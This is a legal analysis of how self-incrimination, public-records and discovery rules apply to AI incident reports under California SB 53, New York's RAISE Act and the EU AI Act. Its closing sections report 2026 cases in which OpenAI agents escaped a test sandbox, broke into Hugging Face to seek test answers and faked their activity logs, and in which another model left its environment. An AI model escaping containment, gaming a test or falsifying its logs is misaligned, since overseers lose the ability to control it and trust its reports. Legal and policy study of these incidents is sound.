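A developer cannot avoid the rule by choosing a different legal form. The Court extended it to labour unions in 1944 and to a three-person law firm in 1974, so it no longer applies only to organisations created by a state. A brief by the U.S. Department of Justice (2019) quotes a district court that applied it to limited liability companies too.

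In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Braswell v. United States* (1988), Randy Braswell tried to use his own privilege against self-incrimination to protect the records of two small corporations. He was their president, and the other directors, his wife and mother, had no authority over the business. A grand jury ordered him to produce the corporations' books but did not require him to testify. He argued that handing over the books would itself be a kind of testimony, because it would confirm that they existed, that he had them and that they were genuine. Earlier cases had allowed a sole proprietor to make that argument.

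Braswell lost by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that he held the records as the corporations' agent, so producing them was the corporations' act and not his own. They added that if agents could refuse, companies would in effect gain a privilege they do not have, and white-collar crime would become much harder to prosecute. The dissenters objected that the government was forcing a person to help convict himself merely because he worked for a company.

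An article published by the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers argues that the basis for *Hale* is no longer valid and that lawyers should consider claiming the privilege for the right client. Unless the Supreme Court overrules *Hale*, an AI developer that claimed the privilege would lose. The same would be true under other states' laws, such as Illinois's SB 315, which the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) lists among the laws on frontier developers.

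### Civil penalties and the privilege

Even if companies had the privilege, it would probably not protect them from the penalties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because those penalties are civil and the Fifth Amendment refers to a "criminal case".

The closest precedent is *United States v. Ward* (1980), which also began with a compulsory incident report. In 1975, oil escaped from a drilling facility in Oklahoma and reached a creek. L. O. Ward, who ran the business in his own name, notified the Environmental Protection Agency, as federal law required, and later sent a fuller written report. That report went to the Coast Guard, which fined him $500. Ward argued that the government had forced him to incriminate himself. Because he was an individual, *Hale* did not decide his claim.

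The U.S. Supreme Court rejected Ward's claim because the penalty was civil. The Court looked first at what Congress had intended, and Congress had called the sanction a "civil penalty". Ward then had to provide "the clearest proof" that the penalty was so punitive in purpose or effect that it was really criminal, and he did not.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act also label their sanctions civil penalties, and the receiving office in each state may pass a report to an enforcer, as happened with Ward's report. A developer could argue that its case is different because the Court thought Ward's penalty resembled compensation for damage, whereas a $1 million penalty for skipping a check may have little to do with any harm. It could add that New York's $3 million ceiling for later violations looks like punishment for repeat offenders.

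The oil-spill statute also barred prosecutors from using Ward's report, or evidence found through it, in a criminal case against him. Neither state's AI law has such a limit. The limit matters because an individual can claim the privilege even in a civil investigation if the answer might later help convict them of a crime. But the Court gave most weight to Congress's intention to create a civil penalty, and a judge would probably do the same with the AI laws. No court appears to have ruled on either law.

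### Records and reports that the law requires

Two other cases would make it hard for developers to refuse, even if they had the privilege and faced criminal charges.

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Shapiro v. United States* (1948), officials demanded sales records that Shapiro, a fruit and vegetable wholesaler, had to keep under wartime price controls. His lawyer asked whether producing them would bring immunity, and the official replied that Shapiro would get whatever immunity the law provided. Shapiro handed them over while claiming the privilege against self-incrimination. By his account, the government used a customer's name and other leads in the records to find evidence that he had made illegal tie-in sales, in which a buyer has to take one product to get another.

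The Court upheld his conviction. It held that the privilege does not cover records the law requires people to keep so that the government can regulate an activity. It cited the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore, who had argued that the state compels a business to keep books but does not compel it to commit the crime the books record. The Court accepted that this power must have some limit but did not say where the limit lay. Justice Felix Frankfurter, dissenting, predicted that businesses unsure of their immunity would hold back records and force officials to go to court for them.

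Wigmore's argument fits AI developers well. SB 53's reporting duty existed before the developer in the example skipped its check, and nothing in the law made the developer skip it. But Shapiro's invoices were routine records of his trade, while an incident report is a new account of one event. In 1968, the Court said the rule covers records of a kind that the business has customarily kept. A developer's test logs probably fit that description, but its incident report may not.

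*California v. Byers* (1971) is closer in that respect, because it concerned a duty to come forward after an accident. California required drivers who had damaged property to stop and give their name and address. Prosecutors charged Byers with passing another car illegally and with failing to stop after the resulting accident. California's highest court thought that the duty to stop would violate the privilege if prosecutors could use what the driver disclosed, so it read a ban on that use into the law.

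The U.S. Supreme Court's *California v. Byers* (1971) set that ruling aside, though no opinion won a majority. Four justices stressed that the law regulated traffic, applied to the general public and required neutral information. They contrasted it with laws that required gamblers and members of Communist organisations to identify themselves, where answering would nearly always help to prove a crime. Justice John Harlan cast the fifth vote. He thought the risk of self-incrimination was real, but that the state needed drivers to report themselves, was not trying to secure convictions, and required very little information.

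Frontier developers resemble California's drivers more than gamblers, even though they are a tiny group by comparison. Training a large model is lawful, and a critical safety incident can happen without anyone committing a crime. Harlan's reasoning helps the states less, because an incident report must contain much more than a name and address.

*Byers* also suggests, by analogy, that a privilege, if developers had one, would let them leave only the incriminating answers out of a report, not refuse to send it. The four justices noted that, under an earlier ruling, a driver who had stopped and given his name could decline to say more. In that earlier case, a bootlegger had filed no tax return because it would have revealed illegal income. The Court held that he could have objected to particular questions on the form, but not refused to file it. Even without a privilege, a developer can often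 omit the skipped check from California's form.

### The EU rule on facts and admissions

EU law on companies' right to silence comes mainly from competition cases. The European Commission suspected Orkem, a French chemical company, of fixing prices and demanded written answers to its questions. In *Orkem* (1989), the European Court of Justice allowed the Commission to demand facts and existing documents, even if these would help to prove an infringement. But the Commission could not demand answers "which might involve an admission", as quoted in *Orkem v Commission (Judgment)*, a case summary. The Commission has to prove the infringement itself.

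The Commission could therefore ask factual questions about meetings between producers, but it could not ask Orkem to describe "every step or concerted measure" considered or adopted to support price increases, because by answering, Orkem would have admitted taking part in price-fixing.

Companies later sought an absolute right to silence, but the EU's lower court rejected it in *Mannesmannröhren-Werke* (2001), holding that it would go further than their rights of defence require.

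The AI Office can use its power to request information in much the same way. It could ask the developer in the example for the date of each safety check and the name of the person who approved the release. It probably could not ask why the company failed to mitigate a systemic risk, because that question assumes the infringement.

Some of the information that EU law or the Code requires is closer to an admission:

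| Information required | Where the duty appears | How close it is to an admission |
|---|---|---|
| Dates, model and harm | Code | Factual |
| Chain of events | Code | Factual, even if it includes the skipped check |
| Root cause analysis, including failed safeguards | Code | Close, because the company must judge its own conduct |
| Departures from the company's framework, with reasons | Code | Close, but a departure is not always a breach of the AI Act |
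| Infringement of fundamental-rights law | Article 73 | An admission if the provider itself is responsible |
| Nature of the non-compliance | Article 20 | An admission |

Wording makes a great difference under *Orkem*. If the Commission demanded that a developer write "We failed to take adequate steps against systemic risk", the developer could probably refuse, because the sentence admits an infringement. "We did not run the monitoring test before the March release" only states a fact, but it would give the Commission most of what it needs.

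A developer's reason for skipping a test is harder to classify than the omission itself. If the developer skipped the test because a manager wanted to save two days, that is also a fact, but it is strong evidence of negligence. Since a model provider can be fined only if it acted intentionally or negligently, a company would have a better argument for withholding its reason than for withholding the fact that it skipped the test.

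### Does *Orkem* cover a duty to report?

No EU court appears to have decided whether *Orkem* applies to a report that a company must file without being asked. The case concerned a company already under investigation that had received specific questions. An incident report may arrive before the authority suspects anything, and its main purposes include preventing further harm.

A developer would reply that it faces a fine either way. If the Commission could not demand an admission during an investigation, it would be odd if legislators could obtain the same admission by requiring every company to report it. This argument is most persuasive when applied to the Article 20 duty to disclose non-compliance. A court could resolve the conflict by requiring the provider to describe the defect and the facts behind it, but not to concede a breach of the AI Act.

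The Code's non-admission clause does not settle whether a company can refuse to incriminate itself. The Commission could cite the clause as proof that the form requires no admission, but *Orkem* concerned what an answer might reveal, and the clause does not change what a root cause analysis reveals.

Companies that report under the Code have a further difficulty, because *Orkem* protects them only from being compelled to answer. In *Dalmine v Commission* (2004), the EU's lower court confirmed that a company may stay silent only if it would otherwise have to answer or be penalised. The Commission could argue that a company chose to provide a root cause analysis when it signed the voluntary Code, and so cannot object to having to write one.

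The developer could respond that the Code details a duty that Article 55 makes compulsory. Herbosch relies on the Code to interpret what the AI Act requires companies to report. If a court did the same, it might decide that Article 55 itself requires a root cause analysis. The developer would then have to report more, but could argue more strongly that the law compelled it to do so.

Legal scholars do not appear to have applied these cases to AI incident reports. The nearest discussions concern data breaches, which companies must report under Article 33 of the General Data Protection Regulation. *Pligt til selvinkriminering*, a student thesis from Aalborg University in Denmark, concludes that this duty is incompatible with the right against self-incrimination. A thesis carries little legal weight, but Thomas Helbing's *Notification to the Supervisory Authority (Article 33 GDPR)*, a German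 practical guide, describes a widespread fear among companies that a notice will trigger investigations of the company or the people involved.

### What the European Court of Human Rights adds

EU courts interpret the right to a fair trial in light of the European Convention on Human Rights. SCC Online reports that the Court of Justice has said part of Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights corresponds to Article 6(1) of the Convention. The European Court of Human Rights has held that Article 6 includes a right to silence, although the text does not mention one.

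The Strasbourg court gives less weight than American courts to a penalty's label. It also considers the nature of the offence and the severity of the punishment. In *Grande Stevens v. Italy* (2014), it treated Italian fines for market manipulation as criminal in substance, although Italian law called them administrative. *Consob sanction proceedings*, a law-firm note on JD Supra, explains that an adviser to the Court of Justice later relied on that judgment in a case about an individual's right to silence.

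A fine of 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover could well count as criminal under this approach. That would strengthen the company's claim to fair-trial rights, but would not necessarily give it the same right to silence as an individual. The Strasbourg court does not appear to have settled how far companies have that right, and the EU courts still apply the narrower *Orkem* rule to them.

### Employees in the United States

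SB 53 and the RAISE Act require the developer to report incidents. They do not require any particular employee to write the report, and they do not fine employees for the company's violations. An engineer who only skipped a check may have committed no crime.

The risk is greater if the engineer tried to hide the omission. Suppose the engineer deleted a log after learning that investigators wanted it. That could be obstruction of justice, and a sentence in the incident report explaining what happened to the log could help convict the engineer.

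The engineer would still have to hand over any company records in their possession. In *Wilson v. United States* (1911), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a company officer cannot withhold its books to protect himself, although he may refuse to incriminate himself on the witness stand. In 1957, the Court likewise held that a union official who told a grand jury he did not have the union's books could refuse to say where they were. The engineer could also refuse to answer an investigator's questions about the deleted log.

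Writing an incident report falls between those two cases. The engineer produces a company document but has to compose new statements, perhaps from memory, rather than hand over existing files. That seems closer to testimony, so the government probably could not force the engineer to write an account of their own crime. No court appears to have decided this for an AI incident report.

The Fifth Amendment restricts only the government, so a private developer could generally dismiss an engineer who refused to explain what happened. The engineer might argue that the company was acting for the state because it needed the explanation for a compulsory report. In *Garrity v. New Jersey* (1967), the Supreme Court barred prosecutors from using statements that police officers had made under threat of losing their jobs. But those officers worked for the government, and it is uncertain whether a reporting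 law would turn a private company's threat into government compulsion.

An engineer who writes the report without claiming the privilege against self-incrimination may lose the chance to claim it later. In *Garner v. United States* (1976), the Supreme Court let prosecutors use a gambler's tax returns against him because he could have claimed the privilege on the returns but did not. The risk is especially high under California's 24-hour rule, because the engineer may be speaking directly to the police, and someone who is not in custody normally has to claim the privilege expressly.

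*Braswell* may offer some protection to a person who submits a report on the company's behalf. The Court said that prosecutors could not tell a jury that Braswell personally had handed over the records, because he had acted for his corporations. Prosecutors could say that the corporations had produced the records, and the jury could infer from his senior position that he knew what they contained. By analogy, prosecutors might have to present an incident report as the company's statement without naming the employee who signed it. However, the Court was discussing existing records, and it left open what should happen when a company has only one employee and the jury would inevitably guess who had acted.

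The developer can reduce these problems by asking a lawyer or an uninvolved manager to prepare the report from logs and interviews. This works less well if only the engineer knows about the skipped check. The majority in *Braswell* foresaw a similar difficulty, that a substitute might have to search for records without help from the only person who knew where they were.

Engineers who leave the company may have more protection. *Former Corporate Employees and the Collective Entity Doctrine* (2025) reports that federal appeals courts disagree on whether former employees must hand over company records that incriminate them. The appeals court that covers New York has allowed former employees to claim the privilege. A former engineer who kept copies of the logs might therefore be able to refuse a demand that a current colleague would have to obey.

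### Employees in the European Union

Individuals have a broader right to silence in the EU than companies do. Lonardo explains in *The Veiled Irreverence of the Italian Constitutional Court* that *DB v Consob* (2021) was the first case in which the Court of Justice considered how this right applies to individuals in punitive administrative proceedings. Consob, Italy's financial markets regulator, had fined a man known as DB €300,000 for insider trading. He had declined to answer questions at a hearing, and according to Agence Europe's *EU law allows natural person accused of insider trading to remain silent*, Consob fined him another €50,000 for failing to cooperate.

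The Court of Justice of the European Union held that individuals may stay silent when their answers might establish their liability for a crime, or for an offence that carries an administrative penalty of a criminal nature. It refused to apply the narrower *Orkem* rule to them, so they may withhold incriminating facts as well as outright admissions. The right does not excuse delaying tactics or a refusal to attend a hearing, according to the court's press release on the case, *Natural persons who are subject to an administrative investigation for insider dealing* (2021).

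The AI Act's fines generally fall on the provider, so an engineer who answers the AI Office's questions about a skipped check usually exposes only the employer. *DB v Consob* does not let an employee stay silent merely to protect the company. The engineer can refuse only if the answers could lead to their own punishment, which would usually be under another law.

The patient's injury in the hospital example could create such a risk. Negligently causing bodily injury is a crime in Germany, so prosecutors might investigate the engineer who skipped the test. The engineer could decline to explain the omission in an interview with the regulator. The company would still have to report the injury and produce its test records, and it could not use the engineer's silence to justify withholding facts it already knew.

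If an authority compelled the engineer to answer anyway, the answers might be unusable at trial. In *Saunders v. United Kingdom* (1996), government inspectors had required a former chief executive of the brewing company Guinness to answer questions, and prosecutors later read his answers to a jury. The European Court of Human Rights found that this made his trial unfair. It said the protection does not cover material that exists independently of a suspect's will, such as documents seized under a warrant. The hospital system's original test logs would therefore probably not be protected, while an account that a regulator forced the engineer to write probably would be. No court appears to have decided how the rule applies when the employer demands the account for its own incident report.

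## Who else can obtain a report: the public, plaintiffs and courts

In California and New York, journalists, competitors and the owner of the damaged servers cannot get the developer's incident report through a public-records request. But SB 53 and the RAISE Act restrict access only under the public-records laws, and separate laws govern the exchange of documents between litigants and evidence at trial. The owner can still sue, may then be able to demand a copy, and could probably show it to a jury.

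### Requests from the public

California's exemption covers incident reports, employees' reports and the summaries of risk from internal use. The text on Counsel Stack refers only to the California Public Records Act, but the state Legislature has its own records law and federal agencies are subject to the federal Freedom of Information Act. If the state sends a report to either, that copy would need an exemption under the law that applies to the recipient, though the usual exemptions for trade secrets might cover much of it. New York's exemption also covers any report that DIGIT sends to another governmental entity, according to the New York State Senate's text of the reporting section, but a state law cannot bind a federal agency.

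A report can also become public when an enforcer uses it in a lawsuit. If the Attorney General sued over the skipped check and quoted the developer's admission in the complaint, anyone could read the quotation in the court file. A judge could seal the quotation, but both states require a good reason.

Otherwise the public will have to rely on annual summaries. California's emergency office must produce its first from January 1, 2027, and DIGIT a year later. Both must anonymise and aggregate the information and omit anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The news site CalMatters notes that readers will not learn which models were involved, but there are so few frontier developers that readers may be able to guess. If a summary counted one case of deception by an internal model, and newspapers had covered one such case that year, anonymity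 would not protect the company involved. The server owner might recognise its own case, but would still not learn about the skipped check.

Under a 2001 regulation, any EU citizen or resident can request documents that the Commission holds, including those it received from companies. AI incident reports have no blanket exemption. The Commission must refuse a request if disclosure would undermine commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. It normally has to examine each document and release any parts that these exceptions don't cover.

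However, the EU courts let the Commission presume that disclosing some kinds of files would do harm. In *Commission v EnBW* (2014), an energy company requested the Commission's file on a cartel because it wanted compensation. The Court of Justice accepted the presumption and held that a wish to claim damages does not override it unless the claimant shows a need for the documents. No court appears to have decided whether the presumption covers AI incident reports. National access laws govern reports that a national regulator holds.

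### Demanding the report in a lawsuit

A litigant has stronger rights than a journalist, because each side in an American civil case can use discovery to demand relevant documents from the other before trial. California's Public Records Act expressly preserves those rights, and a state appeals court held in *Marylander v. Superior Court* (2000) that the Act's exemptions do not create privileges against discovery. New York's highest court has also treated records requests and discovery as separate ways to obtain documents.

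The server owner would therefore ask the developer for its copy of the report. The developer could not refuse merely because the emergency office could deny a newspaper's request for it.

The state might object, though. Section 1040 of California's Evidence Code protects official information that a public employee acquired in confidence. The protection is absolute if a statute forbids disclosure, but SB 53 only exempts reports from the public-records law, which is probably not enough to make the protection absolute. Without absolute protection, a judge weighs the need for confidentiality against the need for disclosure in the interest of justice. The privilege belongs to the public body, so the developer cannot claim it. If the emergency office claimed it, the office could also ask the judge to stop others from disclosing the information.

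The office could reasonably argue that developers will write less if they expect plaintiffs to read their reports. The owner could answer that developers have to report anyway, and that only the developer knows what happened inside the company. That answer is weaker if the owner can get the same facts from the developer's logs, because the judge may then see little need for the report.

New York judges strike a similar balance without a statute. In *Cirale v. 80 Pine Street Corp.* (1974), people suing over an explosion at a Manhattan building wanted records of the city's inquiry. New York's highest court recognised a privilege for confidential communications to public officers where the public interest requires secrecy, but said an agency must support its claim with specifics. DIGIT therefore could not simply assert that disclosure would be harmful. In either state, the judge might compromise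 by letting only the owner's lawyers and experts see the report.

The owner would learn more from the developer's report under the EU Code of Practice, which includes a root cause analysis, but that report might be harder to get. In *In re Rubber Chemicals* (2007), a federal court in California refused to make a company hand over its communications with the European Commission under the cartel leniency policy, after the Commission objected. A court might give less weight to such an objection if the company had a legal duty to report, because it would have to file even if plaintiffs could later obtain the report.

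Developers can protect their lawyers' advice, but not the facts behind it. If lawyers investigated the agent's deception, the developer could withhold their memo but would still have to say whether it ran the promised check. The developer could lose that protection by attaching the memo to the incident report. In *McKesson HBOC v. Superior Court* (2004), a company had given federal authorities its lawyers' report on an accounting scandal under a confidentiality agreement. A California appeals court held that the company had waived its privilege, so private plaintiffs could obtain the report too. This risk gives a developer's lawyers another reason to prefer an incident report with little detail.

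### Showing the report to a jury

Courts generally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside court that someone offers as proof of what it asserts. The developer therefore could not normally use its own report to prove that its safeguards worked. But federal, California and New York law all let a plaintiff use an opponent's own statement against it. The usual objection to hearsay, that a party cannot cross-examine whoever made the statement, has little force when that party made the statement itself.

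The report's author generally does not need to have seen the events, so a report that a lawyer compiled from logs would still count as the developer's statement. The developer could then dispute what the report meant or call witnesses to say that it was mistaken.

A judge can exclude evidence if its unfair effect on the jury would substantially outweigh its value as proof. The developer would probably object on this ground to the part of the report that explains why the incident qualified for reporting. That part mentions catastrophic risk, and jurors deciding who should pay for broken servers might give this too much weight. The judge could remove that part and admit the rest.

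Unlike SB 53 and the RAISE Act, some laws keep compulsory reports out of court. Federal law, for instance, requires railroads to report accidents but bars the use of those reports in lawsuits for damages over the accidents.

Another rule of evidence usually prevents a plaintiff from using a repair made after an accident to prove negligence, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make repairs. The developer could keep the sentence "We now run the monitoring check before every release" out of evidence. It probably could not exclude "We did not run the monitoring check before the March release", because that sentence describes the failure, not the repair. In *Prentiss & Carlisle v. Koehring-Waterous* (1992), a federal appeals court held that the federal version of the rule did not exclude a manufacturer's analysis of an accident.

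The rule has other exceptions. If the developer testified that better monitoring was impossible, the owner could show that the developer installed it a week later. California's highest court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the state's version does not apply to strict product liability claims, where the plaintiff need not prove negligence. The federal version does apply to them, so whether the evidence is admitted can depend on whether the case is in state or federal court.

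### What private plaintiffs can still claim

The New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* bars private lawsuits under the RAISE Act but leaves ordinary negligence claims open. The server owner could bring such a claim and cite the broken framework as evidence of carelessness.

New York's highest court held in *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005), a case about a fall at the opera house, that breaking an internal rule does not make a company liable if the rule demanded more than ordinary care. A developer that skipped one of its own checks could argue that the check was an extra precaution that a reasonable company might have omitted. That argument is harder to make if every other frontier developer runs the same check.

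California's text is narrower. Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026) lets only the Attorney General sue to recover the civil penalty, but does not mention private claims. A plaintiff might therefore use the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets someone who has lost money or property sue over an unlawful business practice. California's Supreme Court confirmed in *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013) that such a suit is possible even if the law the business broke gives private parties no right to sue. The developer would reply that the legislature wanted only the Attorney General to enforce SB 53. A winning plaintiff could get an injunction and the return of money it had lost to the developer, but not damages.

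To recover damages, the owner would claim negligence. California presumes negligence when a defendant violates a statute and the violation causes the kind of harm the statute was meant to prevent. The skipped check violated SB 53, but the developer could argue that SB 53 was meant to prevent catastrophes, not repair bills. A jury could still treat the developer's published promise as some evidence of what reasonable care required.

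Product liability fits the example incident less well because the developer never sold the agent. It suits claims by people harmed by a commercial chatbot. In the *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), the plaintiff pleads both strict liability for a defective design and negligence.

### Incident disclosures in the lawsuits of 2026

Several plaintiffs in 2026 relied on what AI developers had disclosed about incidents, but none appears to have relied on a report filed under SB 53 or the AI Act.

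The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI on September 29 over its agents' intrusion into Hugging Face. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), much of the complaint's account comes from OpenAI's own technical report and METR's independent one, both published on August 26. LASST quotes OpenAI's description of agents gaining administrative access across several Hugging Face systems in under 13 hours. It also cites METR's report that some agents, in their reasoning, described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical".

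Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that LASST wants an injunction and no damages. Hugging Face, which would have the most obvious claim for damages, is not a party. LASST sued under the Unfair Competition Law and says it was injured because its staff had to spend time responding to the incident. It alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer-crime law rather than SB 53. OpenAI calls the case completely without merit.

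The computer-crime claim requires OpenAI to have acted knowingly, and LASST alleges that it acted with "actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). A California law in force since January 2026 prevents OpenAI from defending itself by arguing that its AI acted autonomously, but it can still argue that nobody at the company knew. Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*).

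In November, four nonprofits sued five developers. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites news reports of incidents and a document Anthropic had filed with the US securities regulator, in which Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. This disclosure was compulsory, because companies must disclose their risks to investors before selling shares to the public, but it was public and concerned future risks.

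California's Attorney General used a disclosure that OpenAI had made to his office to sue the company under unfair-competition and nuisance law. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on November 16, alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing. The complaint is public, so LASST or any other plaintiff can now read the figure. The allegation is not itself evidence for them, but it can help them identify which records to demand.

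### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

EU countries must apply a new Product Liability Directive to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them harm, but not that the manufacturer was at fault.

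European claimants have usually had much weaker rights to demand documents than American claimants. Under Article 9 of the Directive, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. An incident report could well be relevant, and the Directive has no exception for documents the defendant has sent to a regulator.

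Article 10 then makes some facts easier to prove:

| If the claimant shows | The court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence as ordered | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction during reasonably foreseeable use caused the harm | The product was defective |
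| The product was defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm |
| Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | Whichever of the two the claimant could not prove |

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

The patient in the hospital example could use both articles. The patient could ask for the developer's report on the injury, and the developer would risk a presumption against it if it disobeyed a disclosure order. If the report admitted that the developer had skipped a test required by the AI Act, the patient could argue that the system broke a mandatory safety rule. The court would then presume a defect unless the developer proved otherwise. Breaking a commitment under the voluntary Code of Practice probably would not create this presumption.

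Later safety measures can also count against a manufacturer. Under Article 7, a court deciding whether a product was defective considers recalls and other safety interventions, among other circumstances, whereas American judges often keep such evidence from the jury. If the developer's report led a regulator to recall the hospital system, the patient could cite the recall.

The Directive does not help the company whose servers the agent damaged, because only natural persons can claim compensation under it and it does not cover property used exclusively for professional purposes. The company would have to sue under a country's ordinary negligence law, which in most countries means proving fault with limited access to documents. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make such claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

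### The server owner sues

Suppose the developer and the server owner are both in California, and the owner sues there. It claims negligence and a breach of the computer-crime law, which lets the owner of a damaged system sue for damages.

The incident report would both help and hurt the developer's defense. The agent's deception suggests that the developer did not know about the intrusion, which helps against the computer-crime claim, although the hearsay rule may force the developer to prove the deception through witnesses and logs. The owner could also use the deception to support the negligence claim by arguing that the developer's monitoring was inadequate.

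If the developer filed a bare report, the owner would not find the skipped check in it. But if the owner sued, it could demand the test records and ask in writing whether the developer completed every check promised in its framework. The developer would have to answer truthfully under oath. Leaving the check out of the report therefore helps the developer mainly if the owner never sues, settles early or asks the wrong questions.

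The owner would still have to prove that skipping the check caused the damage. The admission could decide the case if the check would have caught the agent before it reached the servers. But if the check would only have revealed the deception a week later, the developer was careless to skip it but did not cause the damage by doing so.

A damages claim can cost a developer more than the state's penalty. Suppose the owner lost $20 million, and knowing about the skipped check would raise its chance of winning from 40% to 70%. That would add $6 million to the developer's expected cost, six times California's maximum penalty for the breach. But if the owner had an 80% chance of learning about the skipped check through discovery anyway, admitting it in a report the owner was sure to obtain would add only a fifth of that, or $1.2 million.

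## What followed when companies disclosed incidents in 2026

The developer in the example incident can only guess at the consequences of an honest report. Several companies disclosed incidents involving their AI agents in 2026, and the authorities' responses offer some evidence. OpenAI, which published many of its own incidents, received subpoenas from at least two states and was sued by California. However, none of these disclosures appears to have been an incident report filed under any of the four instruments.

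### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could hack. It switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks and confined them to a test environment without internet access. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test answers. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
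|---|---|
| May | OpenAI detects irregular activity by its agents |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an autonomous agent broke into its systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 10 August | California's emergency office tells legislators that the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold |
| 21 August | OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 |
| 24 August | Alabama announces a subpoena to OpenAI |
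| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports on the incident |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it on its own. OpenAI says it didn't know it had lost control of its agents until Hugging Face told it about the attack. By then someone had already alerted the FBI, according to a Reuters report cited in Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI announced its role within days of Hugging Face's statement, but investigators might soon have traced the attack to it anyway. A spokesperson said the company had also been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

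On 20 July, OpenAI announced that it had paused a different unreleased model, which had left its test environment and posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. Nobody outside the company appears to have forced it to disclose this.

OpenAI also let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the Hugging Face incident, but limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. At OpenAI's request, they agreed not to examine how effective its safeguards were or how well it had responded. A court deciding whether OpenAI was careless would want to know both. Because the disclosure was voluntary, OpenAI could leave them out, much as the developer in the example can leave the skipped check out of its California report.

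### Why California said no report was due

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, told the August hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. The office does not appear to have explained which part of the definition the hack failed to meet.

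Nobody died or was injured, and the known damage was far below $1 billion, so the incident could qualify only as a model deceiving its developer. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) went through each part of that category in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They were unsure whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, because public accounts didn't cover whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR later reported evidence that they had, finding that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. Snow had given the state's view 16 days earlier.

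SB 53 excludes deception only during an evaluation designed to provoke deception. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, so Arnold and Llerena think the incident arguably falls outside the exclusion. KQED describes the exclusion too broadly when it reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

They expected the remaining requirement, that the deception demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, to be the hardest to satisfy. The agents had caused limited financial harm and no injuries, far short of mass casualties. But the California Attorney General saw a greater danger. He wrote in his November complaint that any product that relies on a computer or an internet connection could be at risk in a future loss of control. If he is right, the emergency office may have read the definition too narrowly. But he did not have to show that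 such an incident could reach SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe.

Legislators remained concerned. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local he believed the incident would have been covered by SB 1047, his earlier bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024.

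### Subpoenas, then a lawsuit

In August, fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI. They demanded that it preserve its documents, protect employees who reported unlawful or harmful conduct, and stop the tests until it could show they were safe, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. They said OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. The attorneys general of California, New York and Illinois, the three states with laws on critical safety incidents, did not sign.

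Alabama then opened its own investigation. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena for all potentially relevant documents, to determine whether OpenAI had violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* reports that California also served an investigative subpoena. California was demanding a fuller account of an incident that its emergency office had said OpenAI did not need to report.

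The EU AI Office found that the documents OpenAI had volunteered were insufficient and followed up with formal questions. It does not appear to have said publicly whether Article 55 required OpenAI to report the incident.

In its lawsuit, California alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight of its tests, and that the company broke its own internal policies. The complaint's title page does not cite SB 53, but the Attorney General could still rely on a breach of that law through the Unfair Competition Law.

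That law may also allow much larger penalties than SB 53, because courts can impose up to $2,500 per violation and count violations by the number of people a company misled. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under that law and a related one, for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh. A company that made the same inaccurate safety promise to millions of customers might worry more about that law than about SB 53.

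In the complaint, the Attorney General uses two of OpenAI's own statements against it. He cites its statement that it learned of the attack from Hugging Face as proof of "alarming gaps" in its monitoring, though the same statement might have suggested that OpenAI had not acted knowingly. He also uses OpenAI's admission that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times to argue that the danger is continuing.

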